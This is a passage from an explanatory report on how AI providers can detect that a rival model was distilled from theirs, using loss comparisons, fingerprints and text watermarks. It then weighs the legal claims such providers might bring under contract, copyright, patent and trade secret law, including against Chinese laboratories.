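Here $\ell$ is the average loss per token of the reference model $R$ or the student $S$ on a candidate teacher's text. Suppose the loss on teacher A's text fell from 1.2 to 0.9 during training, while the loss on teacher B's text fell from 0.8 to 0.7. A is the more likely teacher because the loss on its text fell more (0.3 against 0.1), even though the student's loss is still lower on B's text.

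The reference test also picked out DeepSeek's R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models that had trained on R1's outputs. For one small student model, the test ranked the correct teacher first after just 32 training examples.

But picking the best candidate assumes the true teacher is on the list. The tester also needs a threshold for how far ahead the top candidate must be before making an accusation. When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, they detected 13 of the 19 students. They named no wrong teacher when the right one was removed from the list. When they tested a teacher that had played no part in setting the threshold, they named a wrong one for 5 of the 19 students. An investigator in a real dispute would often be in that second situation.

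The test also needs the student's probabilities, which are easy to get from open-weight models and usually impossible to get from closed ones. It depends on the teacher's reasoning traces too. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they did not identify the teacher of any of the seven public models. OpenAI or Anthropic could run the test with its own hidden traces, but nobody else could check the result unless the company shared those traces.

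### Two awkward results

Rawat and colleagues then tried their test on models whose teachers are disputed or unknown, and they present these results as preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also gave money for the work.

For R1, the test ranked o1 near the top, together with an early version of Alibaba's QwQ. A second test gave a stronger hint. o1 uses unusual characters outside the basic English set more often than most models, so the researchers replaced those characters in o1's text with codes and measured how much worse a suspect model then predicted the text. The gap was 0.94 for R1, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for four models deliberately trained on o1.

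This is the most direct public evidence that R1 learned something from o1, but the gap is suspiciously large. The reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much older and smaller model, so the comparison reflects everything DeepSeek changed between the two. Those changes include newer web pages in the training data, which DeepSeek says contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

In the other result, the test ranked DeepSeek's R1 and the early QwQ as the most likely teachers of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI built itself. Rawat and colleagues don't trust this ranking because they had no suitable earlier version of the model and used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, instead. They suggest that all these models may share traces of o1, which scores too low because its reasoning is hidden. An investigator who took the ranking at face value would accuse OpenAI of copying DeepSeek.

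In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) try to put firmer error rates on such comparisons. They train two sets of "shadow" models, one on the teacher's reasoning and one only on reference answers, and see which set the suspected model resembles. In a small trial, the test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 2%. But the non-distilled models in the trial had never trained on reasoning traces, so it does not show whether the test would wrongly flag a model that learned to reason from another source.

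*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) looks for candidate models that are unusually close to the suspect model and returns a set of possible sources rather than a single one. *Stemma* (2026), a different work from the one on self-identification, needs only text from the suspect model. It assumes that the model's developer hasn't adapted it to evade the test, which is doubtful if the developer has been using resellers to hide its identity.

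### Fingerprints

The owner can also look for behaviour that an unrelated model would be unlikely to share. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) adds optimised strings of text to questions and checks whether the suspect model gives the teacher's characteristic answers. A Llama 2 model scored 0.31 before training on the teacher's ordinary outputs and 0.88 afterwards. Three rival methods scored it no higher after this training than before. The test covered only one student model, so it gives no error rate.

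*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested how well a fingerprint in school mathematics survives when the teacher's mathematics text is only a small part of the student's training data. When 50 of the 1,000 examples were mathematics, the student showed the fingerprint in 57 of 100 test answers, well above the threshold of 22. When there were no mathematics examples, the student never showed it. The fingerprint also never appeared in answers on general topics.

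An owner can also plant a fingerprint on purpose. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) adapts the proxy-model calculation that antidistillation sampling uses to choose tokens that harm a student model, and instead chooses tokens that make the student easy to recognise. The paper reports stronger detection with little loss of quality in mathematics, dialogue and code, even when the student's architecture is unknown.

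### How a watermark gets into a student

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company puts into its model's text and can later check for with a secret key. Companies developed text watermarks to recognise AI writing. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that a student model trained on watermarked text, which they call "radioactive", picks up a faint version of the pattern.

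In the main scheme tested, the model uses a secret key and the previous two tokens to choose a quarter of its vocabulary, the "green list". It adds 3 to the raw score of every green token, which makes each about 20 times more likely relative to the other tokens. The list changes with each pair of tokens, so readers don't notice the bias. Someone with the key can rebuild every list and count the green tokens, which should make up about 25% of ordinary text.

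The excess is tiny in a student. If 26% of its tokens are green when chance would give 25%, 1,000 tokens contain only 10 extra green ones, and chance alone easily moves the count by 14. A million tokens contain 10,000 extra against a normal variation of about 433, which luck can't explain. Sander and colleagues therefore score up to millions of tokens, and count each combination of context and next token only once so that repeated phrases aren't treated as new evidence.

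The owner also has to test token pairs that appeared in the teacher's text, because each green list belongs to one pair and the student inherits a preference only for the pairs in its training data. If the student's weights are public, the owner can run watermarked text through it and check which token it favours at each point. If the student is closed, the owner has to generate new text with it and score only the pairs that the teacher often produces.

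In their main experiment, Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers and used them to fine-tune an older Llama model. With access to the fine-tuned model's weights, they detected the watermark at a p-value below $10^{-5}$ even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A model that had not been trained on watermarked text would give a result that extreme less than once in 100,000 tests.

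### Testing a closed student

The text-only version is much weaker. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested it on 1,200 distilled student models, allowing one false alarm per 1,000 models that had not learned from the watermarked one. It detected 29% of the students when the watermark depended on one previous token and 1.3% when it depended on three. The paper's own method detected 79% and 45%, respectively.

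They feed the student's text to a small, clean model and calculate how that model's weights would have to change to make such text likelier. They do the same with the teacher's text under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that the teacher never used. After removing the changes that any mathematics text would cause, they rank the keys by how closely each one's changes match the student's:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key}}{1{,}000}$$

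If two decoys beat the real key, $p$ is 0.003. The test needs no theory of how scores are distributed, because the decoys show which scores arise by chance.

The method is much less reliable when the training text includes other data. With the three-token watermark, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text carried the mark, and its detection rate passed 90% only when about three-quarters of the text did. The owner also has to guess what the student was trained on. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected 83% of students trained on mathematics when it used similar mathematics questions, but only 4% with programming questions and 1% with general chat.

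The watermark survived mild compression and further reinforcement learning. Rewriting the text before training or fine-tuning the student further afterwards made the watermark harder to detect in the student's answers, although a test that used the student's weights could still find it. Commercial models usually go through several rounds of training, so detection rates for freshly distilled students probably overstate how often the watermark would be detected in commercial models.

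### Which companies watermark their text?

Until recently this was mostly an academic matter. Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024) reported that Google would watermark text from Gemini's app and website. EU rules have since pushed others to follow. On 14 August, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of Google's scheme, in which the key determines the choice between words Claude was already likely to use. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark now applies worldwide to new models and several older ones, including when they are used through the API and cloud platforms.

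OpenAI's watermark is much less useful against distillation. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that the watermark covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and that API customers get it only if they ask. A distiller is unlikely to ask for it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

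Chang and colleagues tested Google's scheme on small student models trained entirely on watermarked mathematics. The three-token version detected 78% of them, again with one false alarm per 1,000. Claude's watermark may do worse on programming, the skill that Alibaba and MiniMax allegedly wanted. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark because a program often allows only one correct next token.

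These dates also make it hard to interpret a claim by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 21 July 2026, according to MeriTalk, he discussed punishing Chinese companies for distillation. In the same interview, he said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, as The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business* also reports. Anthropic announced its text watermark more than three weeks later, and OpenAI announced its own in October. Bessent may have meant Gemini's watermark or one that a company had kept secret, or he may have used the word for any sign of copying.

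### Traces without deliberate distillation

Even a test that perfectly detected the teacher's text would not rule out an innocent explanation, because a developer can pick up such text from web pages, public datasets or, as Sander and colleagues point out, paid annotators who use ChatGPT.

A likelihood ratio shows how much this matters. It divides the chance of a positive test if the developer deliberately distilled the teacher by the chance if it didn't. Take Chang and colleagues' better result, 79% detection with 0.1% false alarms, and assume at first that innocent developers never have the teacher's text:

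$$\frac{0.79}{0.001} = 790$$

An investigator who began with a 25% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 3, would multiply those odds by 790 and end up 99.6% sure. Now suppose that one in five innocent developers trained on enough of the teacher's text by accident to test positive just as often:

$$\frac{0.79}{0.2 \times 0.79 + 0.8 \times 0.001} \approx 5$$

The same positive test now raises the suspicion from 25% to only 62%. A more accurate test wouldn't help, because the ratio would stay at 5 even with no false alarms. A p-value of $10^{-30}$ can make it practically certain that the text was in the training data, but the probability of deliberate collection would still be no higher than 62%.

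The one-in-five figure is invented, and the true one depends on the case. If it were one in 50, the ratio would be about 47 and the suspicion would rise to 94%. Accidental contamination is less plausible when little of the teacher's text is online, as with a model released a few weeks earlier or one that few people can use, like Claude Mythos 5. It is also less plausible when the test needs a large share of watermarked text to work. Chang and colleagues' test is insensitive to small amounts, which makes it worse at catching distillers but also means that a scattering of web pages probably wouldn't trigger it. Sander and colleagues' test is more sensitive and could react to much less.

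A model can also acquire traces of another model indirectly. If a start-up distils R1, as DeepSeek's licence allows, its model may inherit whatever R1 picked up from OpenAI's models. The start-up's model would then look as if it had been distilled from OpenAI's, even though the start-up had never sent OpenAI a request.

### What could a test prove in court?

A watermark test could give a court good evidence that a teacher's text was in the training data, especially if the student's weights are public. The owner would have to show that it chose the watermark key before the student's training, because someone who tries 1,000 keys afterwards should expect one to reach a p-value of 0.001 by chance. Similarity tests would be easier to attack, since the other side's expert could ask about teachers missing from the list and point to gpt-oss.

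Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, so a positive result would look the same whether a laboratory collected the text through thousands of fake accounts or downloaded it in a public dataset.

A positive test also doesn't measure how much the teacher's text contributed to the student's abilities. Rawat and colleagues could recognise a teacher after 32 training examples, far too few to explain a strong model's abilities. Measuring the contribution would require retraining the student without the text, and normally only the student's developer has the data and computing power to do that.

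The owner's account records can supply some of the missing evidence. Sander and colleagues also tested the case where the owner has kept the outputs that the suspect may have used. When 0.1% of those saved outputs had gone into the student's training, the p-value was around $10^{-6}$, and when 10% had, it fell below $10^{-30}$. An owner could therefore test the student on answers sent to a suspicious group of accounts, then on similar answers sent to nobody. A much stronger result for the first set would suggest that those conversations reached the student, which general contamination of the web wouldn't explain. The laboratory that trained the student could still reply that it bought the conversations from a reseller who sold them to everyone.

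## Would a court enforce the terms?

A US court would probably hold a laboratory to OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms if the laboratory had opened the accounts itself. The provider could still lose, because federal copyright law sometimes overrides such contracts. Even if the provider won, it might recover little money.

No court is known to have decided the question. As of early December 2026, no AI provider is publicly known to have sued anyone for distilling its models. Anthropic, for example, took its complaint about Alibaba to senators rather than to court. A provider could have brought a claim in arbitration without outsiders knowing, since arbitrations are usually private.

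The best-known argument against the terms comes from *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Peter Henderson, who teaches computer science and public affairs at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. They noted that AI companies had suspended accounts but never asked a court for damages or an order against a user. They think the companies had good reason not to sue, because a court might not enforce the terms. Their December 2024 draft made the same argument, before anyone accused DeepSeek of distillation.

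### Did the laboratory agree to anything?

US courts treat online terms differently depending on how the site presents them. Terms that a user has to click to accept are binding, but terms that merely sit behind a link somewhere on a website are not. Some sign-up pages fall between the two, with a notice near the button saying that continuing means accepting the terms. Henderson and Lemley put ChatGPT in this middle group and note that Claude requires users to accept its terms before opening an account. They consider this a low hurdle that any AI company could clear.

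Whether the user had an account matters. Meta sued Bright Data, a company that collects web data, for scraping Facebook and Instagram, and lost in 2024 because Bright Data could read the public pages without logging in. Someone who used ChatGPT only without logging in might make the same argument. But the large campaigns allegedly used accounts, which Anthropic calls fraudulent and says broke its terms and regional limits, according to Fortune (2026).

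A Chinese laboratory that signed up under a false name would have a weak defence if it argued that it can't have a contract with a company that refuses to serve it. Under ordinary contract law, the company it tricked can either cancel the contract or keep it and sue for breach, but the laboratory can't rely on its own deception to escape.

The provider must show that whoever clicked "accept" was acting for the laboratory. An engineer who opened an account for work probably was, but a reseller with hundreds of other customers may not have been. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* warns that intermediaries and companies in several countries make it hard to establish who is a party to the contract. A thief who uses another company's API key doesn't accept any terms by doing so, and the provider would have to rely on some other law.

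### Proving a breach

Hulse, Newby and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick think unauthorised distillation would probably breach the teacher model's terms of use (*DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*). A laboratory that sells a general chatbot could hardly deny that it competes with OpenAI, but it would be harder to prove that it trained on OpenAI's outputs.

Suing in the US would help a developer get evidence of distillation, because each side can demand the other's internal documents, which could include training data and engineers' messages. A Chinese defendant might refuse, because Chinese law requires government approval before a company hands data stored in China to a foreign court. The judge could then tell the jury to assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the defendant.

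A provider could also sue over a breach it can prove from its own logs, such as automated collection or an account opened under a false name. It wouldn't have to prove that the laboratory trained on its answers, but it would struggle to prove its losses. If the laboratory paid for the answers and never trained on them, the provider may have made money.

A breach of the terms is not in itself theft, though some US officials prefer that word. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that "theft" would have no limits if it covered every violation of a website's terms.

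### Can copyright law override the contract?

A laboratory that had plainly accepted the terms and broken them would still have a defence called preemption. State law governs most contracts in the United States. The federal Copyright Act overrides any right under state law equivalent to copyright, such as a right to stop people copying a text or making new works from it. Without this rule, each state could set up its own copyright system. Courts disagree about whether a promise in a contract can create a right equivalent to copyright.

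| Case | What the defendant took | Who owned copyright in it | Did the contract claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCD v. Zeidenberg (Seventh Circuit, 1996) | Telephone listings | Nobody | Yes |
| ML Genius v. Google (Second Circuit, 2022) | Transcribed song lyrics | The songs' rights holders | No |
| X Corp. v. Bright Data (California district court, 2024) | Public posts on X | Mostly X's users | No |
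| Reddit v. Anthropic (California district court, 2026) | Reddit posts | Mostly Reddit's users | Yes, so far |

In each of these cases, the company that sued didn't own the copyright, so ownership can't explain the different results. The judges disagreed about what a contract adds.

ProCD sold a telephone directory on disc under a licence that forbade commercial use. A customer, Zeidenberg, put the listings into his own commercial product. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that copyright binds everyone, whereas a contract binds only its parties, so the two rights aren't equivalent. On that reasoning, almost any contract survives copyright preemption. The law firm Perkins Coie calls the ruling typical and says courts have routinely rejected preemption as a defence to contract claims. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* adds Bowers v. Baystate, in which a court enforced a promise not to reverse-engineer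 software. The paper argues that the general freedom to take a product apart never allowed buyers to ignore the terms on which they got it.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, took the opposite view in the Genius case. Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and it accused Google of copying the transcriptions into its search results. Genius couldn't sue for copyright infringement because it didn't own the songs, so it sued for breach of its terms. The court held that the terms restricted copying and the making of new works, which copyright covers. Henderson and Lemley call this "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation, since an AI company also uses its terms to control text it probably has no copyright in.

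X Corp. lost on a different kind of preemption. Judge Alsup found that enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act, even if the rights they created weren't equivalent to copyright. X's users had given it permission to display their posts, but not to stop others from using them. The terms would also forbid copying that the law allows as fair use, an exception for some unlicensed uses. And they would restrict material, such as user names and counts of likes, that Congress had left free to use. Alsup distinguished these standard terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of people, from a deal that two sophisticated companies negotiate.

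Henderson and Lemley think the ban on training has all the same faults. OpenAI gives users whatever rights it has in the outputs, then restricts how they can use those outputs. The ban also stops rivals from claiming fair use, the same defence AI companies rely on when they train on other people's books and websites.

The Genius and X cases are an imperfect comparison for distillation. Anyone could read the pages in those cases, whereas a distiller uses an account to generate new text that wouldn't otherwise exist. OpenAI's business terms also don't stop a customer from copying, publishing or selling the model's answers, but they do forbid using them to develop competing models. A judge who follows ProCD would treat that restriction as an ordinary contractual promise, though the Second Circuit might still treat it as an attempt to control new works made from the text.

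The Reddit ruling helps the providers, although it went against Anthropic. Reddit sued in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped its posts to train Claude in breach of its user agreement. Anthropic replied that these were really copyright claims, which only a federal court could hear. On 30 March 2026, Judge Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026). She found that the agreement's limits on commercial scraping imposed duties beyond those in copyright law. Reddit still has to prove its claims.

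If Anthropic had won that argument, a distiller could have used it against Anthropic. Henderson and Lemley predicted this difficulty. AI companies that scrape the web benefit from broad preemption because it protects them from website owners, but to sue a distiller they would have to argue that preemption is narrow. They also make unsympathetic plaintiffs, and a judge who disliked their position might expand preemption. This could be one reason that none is known to have sued a distiller.

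The law is least settled in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. In a 2017 survey, the legal scholar Guy Rub listed the Ninth Circuit among the courts that follow ProCD, but Henderson and Lemley think it may be moving the other way. Judges Alsup and Thompson, who sit in the same California district, reached opposite results. An arbitrator might decide the point instead of a court, since both companies' terms generally send claims for damages to arbitration. Courts rarely correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes, and the decision wouldn't bind anyone else.

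### If the outputs have no copyright

US copyright protects works with human authors, so text that a model writes by itself probably belongs to no one. Copyright law might therefore seem not to apply to the text or affect the contract.

Most courts, including the Sixth Circuit, have held that preemption reaches further than copyright protection does. Congress deliberately left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and a state would defeat that choice if it let companies create rights in them. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group (2004), holding that ideas fall outside copyright's subject matter, so the Copyright Act doesn't preempt a claim over them. Henderson and Lemley hope other courts will ignore that decision.

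The outcome for AI text depends on whether a court treats it as a literary work that lacks protection, like a bare list of facts in a book, or as something the Copyright Act doesn't deal with at all. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to choose the first and so allow the defence, but they know of no case that directly decides the question. If they are wrong, the providers' terms are much safer. In a court that follows ProCD, the lack of copyright makes little difference either way, because the telephone listings in that case had no copyright protection.

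### Is the ban an unlawful restraint on competition?

Henderson and Lemley consider the bans on competing models "noxious as a matter of public policy" and think they are the terms courts are least likely to enforce. US antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers. When the data company hiQ argued that LinkedIn had to let it collect public profiles, a court rejected the antitrust part of its case. Courts are more suspicious when a company will deal only with customers who promise not to compete. In 2024, a judge let a case proceed against LinkedIn for allegedly giving better API access to companies that made such promises. Even without an antitrust violation, a court can refuse to enforce a contract that goes against public policy.

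The strength of this objection depends on the clause. OpenAI's restriction is fairly narrow, since it forbids training a competing model on OpenAI's outputs but lets a customer compete using other data. Anthropic's terms look much more like a promise not to compete, because they also forbid using Claude to build a competing product of any kind. A programmer who asked Claude to fix a bug in a rival chatbot's code would be in breach.

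California law disfavours contracts that stop people from carrying on a business, but the state's Supreme Court held in Ixchel v. Biogen (2020) that restraints between businesses are lawful if they are reasonable. A provider could point out that rivals are free to distil R1 or Kimi K2 instead. The laboratory could answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all impose similar bans, so nobody can buy access to their best models without accepting one. A court seems likely to find OpenAI's clause reasonable, but Anthropic's broader ban is more doubtful.

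### What would the provider win?

Damages for breach of contract are supposed to put the provider where it would have been if the customer had kept its promise. Here, the loss is the profit on customers who chose the student model instead of the teacher. A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

$$\text{loss} = S \times c \times d \times m$$

$S$ is the student's sales, $c$ is the share of those sales that the provider would otherwise have made, $d$ is the share of them that the student won because of distillation, and $m$ is the provider's profit margin.

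Suppose the student earns $100 million and the provider's margin is 50%. The loss is $1.5 million if $c$ is 30% and $d$ is 10%, but $15 million if $c$ is 60% and $d$ is 50%. Nobody can observe either share directly, and the two sides' experts would dispute both.

The calculation is even harder when the defendant is Chinese. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell in China, so they lose no sales when a Chinese customer picks DeepSeek. An open-weight model may have few sales to count in any country, even if it takes many customers from the provider, because people can download it for free.

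Henderson and Lemley go further and doubt that a provider could show any injury. One problem with X's claim was that X didn't own the posts, and they think a company that disclaims ownership of its outputs would have the same problem. That seems too strong, because a provider can lose customers to a rival whether or not it owns the text the rival trained on. Their argument that the damages would be hard to calculate is more convincing.

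Calculating damages may not matter for Anthropic, because its terms cap them at a year's fees. OpenAI's cap doesn't cover deliberate breaches. Either company could instead ask for the distilling laboratory's gains, but US courts rarely award those for breach of contract, and usually only when the breach was deliberate. The company would still have to show how much of the gain came from its model's outputs.

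An order to stop using the student model could be worth more to the provider than damages. Judges normally grant such orders only when money isn't an adequate remedy, so the difficulty of calculating damages would help the provider get one.

A dispute between two legal technology companies shows what a provider might ask a court for. Fastcase sued Alexi, a Canadian company, in a federal court in Washington on 26 November 2025, alleging that Alexi had used licensed data to build a competing product (LawNext, 2025). Fastcase wants the court to order the training data and the model's weights destroyed, and to award it damages and Alexi's profits, according to LawFuel's *Clio's Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*. Alexi denies any breach. It says the agreement was never meant to stop it from using the data as source material for a generative AI product (Proskauer, 2025).

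Fastcase has an easier case than OpenAI or Anthropic would, because it knows who signed its licence and who received the data. If it gets a court to order the weights destroyed, AI providers could ask for the same order. This would do much less against an open-weight model, because thousands of other people might have downloaded the weights before the developer deleted its own copy.

### People who never accepted the terms

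A developer who finds Claude's answers in a public dataset and trains on them has not agreed to Anthropic's terms. Courts have occasionally enforced restrictions on a particular object, such as a copy of a program, against its next owner. Henderson and Lemley see no similar basis for restricting AI text, because the provider neither owns the text nor attaches a contract to it.

The provider could sue the customer who passed the answers on. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this customer has broken the terms either, since AI companies generally allow users to share outputs. Their doubt applies less to Anthropic, which forbids customers to help anyone else build a competing model. But if the customer is a student or a small business, winning would bring in little money and wouldn't stop the laboratory that used the data.

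*License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, describes ways to collect such data on a larger scale. A company could resell access to Anthropic's API and keep its customers' transcripts, or offer a browser extension through which ordinary Claude users sell their conversations. Thousands of people might each sell a few, which would make it impractical for Anthropic to sue them all.

The laboratory that buys the transcripts is a more useful target for the provider. US law allows a claim against an outsider who knowingly persuades someone to break a contract, and a laboratory that commissioned the data from a reseller might have done so. Preemption could block this claim too. Reddit's claim survived because Judge Thompson found that it protected users' privacy, which would be harder to argue for an AI company complaining that a rival obtained its outputs. If the laboratory secretly controlled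 the reseller, as Anthropic says MiniMax did, the provider could also argue that the two were one company and that the terms therefore bound the laboratory from the start.

### Collecting from a company in China

Before a US court can hear a provider's case against a Chinese laboratory, it needs authority over the laboratory. Accepting terms that name a court usually gives that court authority. A laboratory that denies accepting the terms will also deny the court's authority, and the provider would then have to argue that the laboratory deliberately directed its conduct at an American company. If the provider won, it would still have to collect any damages from the laboratory.

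The provider must also deliver the claim formally. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court papers abroad, but it doesn't accept them by post, so the provider has to send them through China's Ministry of Justice. This can take many months. American judges disagree about whether the law allows the provider to email them instead. If the laboratory has a subsidiary in the United States, the provider may be able to deliver the papers there.

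A Chinese court would then have to recognise the American judgment before the provider could seize anything in China. The two countries have no treaty that requires this. Chinese courts can recognise a foreign judgment if the other country's courts recognise Chinese ones, and a Wuhan court recognised a California judgment on this basis in 2017. Chinese courts can also refuse on grounds of sovereignty or public interest. That risk is considerable here, since China's commerce ministry has called the distillation accusations baseless.

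Arbitration is the better route in theory. China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, which requires courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards except on limited grounds. The provider also avoids the Hague procedure for starting the case, because arbitration rules allow simpler notice. But a court may refuse to enforce an award if the defendant never validly agreed to arbitrate, or if the award conflicts with public policy. If the only evidence of agreement is a click by someone using a false name and a stolen card, the laboratory has a serious argument that it never agreed, and a Chinese court would decide the question.

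If the laboratory has assets outside China, the provider can try to enforce the award there instead. It could ask a US court to confirm the award and then try to seize American bank accounts or money that American customers owe the laboratory. Singapore also enforces awards under the Convention, which would help against a company that runs its foreign business from there. Alibaba, with its large international operations, is much more exposed than a laboratory that keeps its staff, computers and money in China. A provider with a claim against a Chinese parent normally can't seize a subsidiary's bank account, but it might be able to seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary.

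None of these obstacles would protect xAI. It is an American company with assets in the United States, and Musk has already testified that it "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI would still have to prove which terms xAI had accepted and how much business OpenAI lost because of the distillation.

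## Does any other law forbid distillation?

Several other laws could apply to a distiller, whether or not it accepted the provider's terms, but none clearly forbids training on another model's answers. Copyright and patents offer providers little protection. Trade secret law might cover a campaign run through fake accounts, though lawyers disagree about this. The main US law against hacking covers some of the ways distillers get access, especially using stolen keys, but not the training itself. EU law has similar gaps. China's amended competition law fits the alleged conduct well.

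### Copyright

US copyright requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025). The Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt generally isn't enough to make someone the author of the answer.

People can still own parts of a model's output. Law360's *Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025) gives two examples from the Copyright Office's report: someone puts their own work into the prompt and it remains recognisable in the output, or someone edits or arranges the output creatively. A novelist who asks Claude to polish a chapter, for instance, keeps the copyright in whatever remains of her own writing. In each case the owner is the customer. The customer in a distillation campaign is the distiller, who would therefore have a better claim to the answers than Anthropic or OpenAI.

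A provider could argue instead that the student is an unauthorised copy of the teacher. Hulse and colleagues doubt this would work. Copyright protects expression, whereas a model consists mostly of numerical weights. The student may also have a different architecture. People do write the teacher's training code, but the distiller never sees it.

The copyright rulings against Ross Intelligence, an AI developer, are of limited use to providers trying to stop distillation. Ross trained a legal search tool on Westlaw's summaries of court rulings in order to compete with Westlaw, and a Delaware judge rejected its fair-use defence in February 2025. The Third Circuit has since ruled against Ross too, though it stressed that the case didn't concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Westlaw's human editors wrote those summaries, whereas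 a distiller trains on a model's answers and needs a fair-use defence only if someone else holds copyright in them.

### Patents

A patent binds people who never agreed to a contract, including those who invented the same thing independently. Hulse and colleagues therefore think patents could be a provider's best protection. They outline a claim with three steps: using a new and inventive teacher model, generating outputs from it, and training a student on them. The patent might also claim the student as the product of that process. They cite a study in which courts permanently ordered the infringer to stop after about four in five infringement verdicts between competitors.

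Such a patent would be hard to get. Distillation has been public knowledge since at least 2015, so the novelty would have to come from the teacher. The application would then have to explain how the teacher works, and every competitor could read it. US courts are also wary of software patents. In Recentive v. Fox (2025), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data doesn't qualify for a patent.

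Enforcing the patent could be harder still. The teacher runs on the provider's servers, so the provider arguably performs the first two steps itself. A defendant normally infringes a process patent only if it performs every step or controls whoever performs the others. A claim that covered only the training would avoid this problem, but US patents don't cover training done in China. US law does restrict imports of products made abroad by a patented process, but in Bayer v. Housey (2003) the Federal Circuit limited that rule to physical goods, so it may not cover a downloaded file of weights.

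The provider would also have to detect the infringement. Hulse and colleagues suggest writing a watermark into the patent claim, so that finding the watermark in a student model would help prove the case. This depends on watermarks surviving in commercial models, which is doubtful. Sokhansanj notes that the frontier companies haven't alleged patent infringement.

### What secret does a distiller take?

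Trade secret law is more promising because it protects information that has no copyright or patent. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), the owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

A closed model's weights easily meet both conditions, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the trade secret law firm Beck Reed Riden. But a distiller gets only the model's answers, which the provider sells to any eligible customer and usually lets that customer publish, so an ordinary answer is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret.

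*When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that the secret is the model's learned behaviour, and that the answers are only the means of extracting it. It also accepts that no court protects a competitor's general ability to do something well. This weakens the argument, because a student model that learns to fix bugs from 100,000 of Claude's solutions has gained a skill, and Anthropic would struggle to tell a judge exactly which secret information the student now holds.

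Hidden reasoning is a better candidate, because providers withhold it and customers can't simply buy it. Sokhansanj agrees that the case would be different if distillers could get full private reasoning traces or token probabilities, but he wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. OpenAI had already alleged that DeepSeek's employees extracted its models' reasoning, and Anthropic later said that Alibaba had trained on Claude's reasoning. If a provider could prove such an allegation, Sokhansanj's main objection would be much weaker. But the provider would have to show that the distiller got the hidden trace, not just an explanation that the model wrote afterwards on request.

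### The insurance quotes

The closest US precedent is a trade secret case about life insurance quotes. Compulife runs a website where anyone can get quotes, and it encrypts the database of rates behind them, some of which aren't public. A competitor used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days, which would have taken a person thousands of hours, according to Beck Reed Riden. In 2020, the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that Compulife had let the public take as many quotes as a person could collect, but not necessarily as many as a bot could. The whole collection could therefore be a trade secret even though no single quote was.

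After a second trial, Judge Brasher (2024), in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, upheld the finding that the competitors had taken a trade secret. Estimates of the number of quotes taken ranged from 3 million to 43.5 million, and nobody knew what share of the database they represented. The court considered it sufficient that the competitors had taken so many that they threatened Compulife's business. It upheld $184,225.87 in damages and twice that amount in punitive damages. Sokhansanj writes only that the court let the claim proceed, which understates Compulife's success.

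Parts of the ruling would help an AI provider. One defendant had gained access by emailing Compulife and pretending to work with a licensed customer. He argued that Compulife should have checked, but the court held that it wasn't unreasonable for Compulife to believe him. A court could reject the same argument from a laboratory that fooled a provider's sign-up checks. The court also repeated that a method can be improper even if no other law forbids it.

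But Compulife's quotes came straight from the secret database, so someone who collected every quote for 50-year-old non-smokers would have that part of it. Claude's answers don't contain any of its weights, even if someone collects a million of them. The reasoning about robots also transfers badly to an API, which a provider sells so that software can send requests in bulk. The provider would have to object to the disguises and the evasion of limits rather than to automation or volume.

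### Are fake accounts improper means?

The federal definition of "improper means" includes misrepresentation but excludes reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it. A laboratory that uses a false name to study Claude's answers seems to be doing both.

*When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that an API customer has only conditional access, and that study becomes misappropriation when the customer uses false identities, shared credentials and disguised routes. The essay relies on the statute's references to electronic espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. The duty of secrecy fits poorly because AI companies' customers don't generally promise to keep the answers secret, and "misrepresentation" describes a fake account much better.

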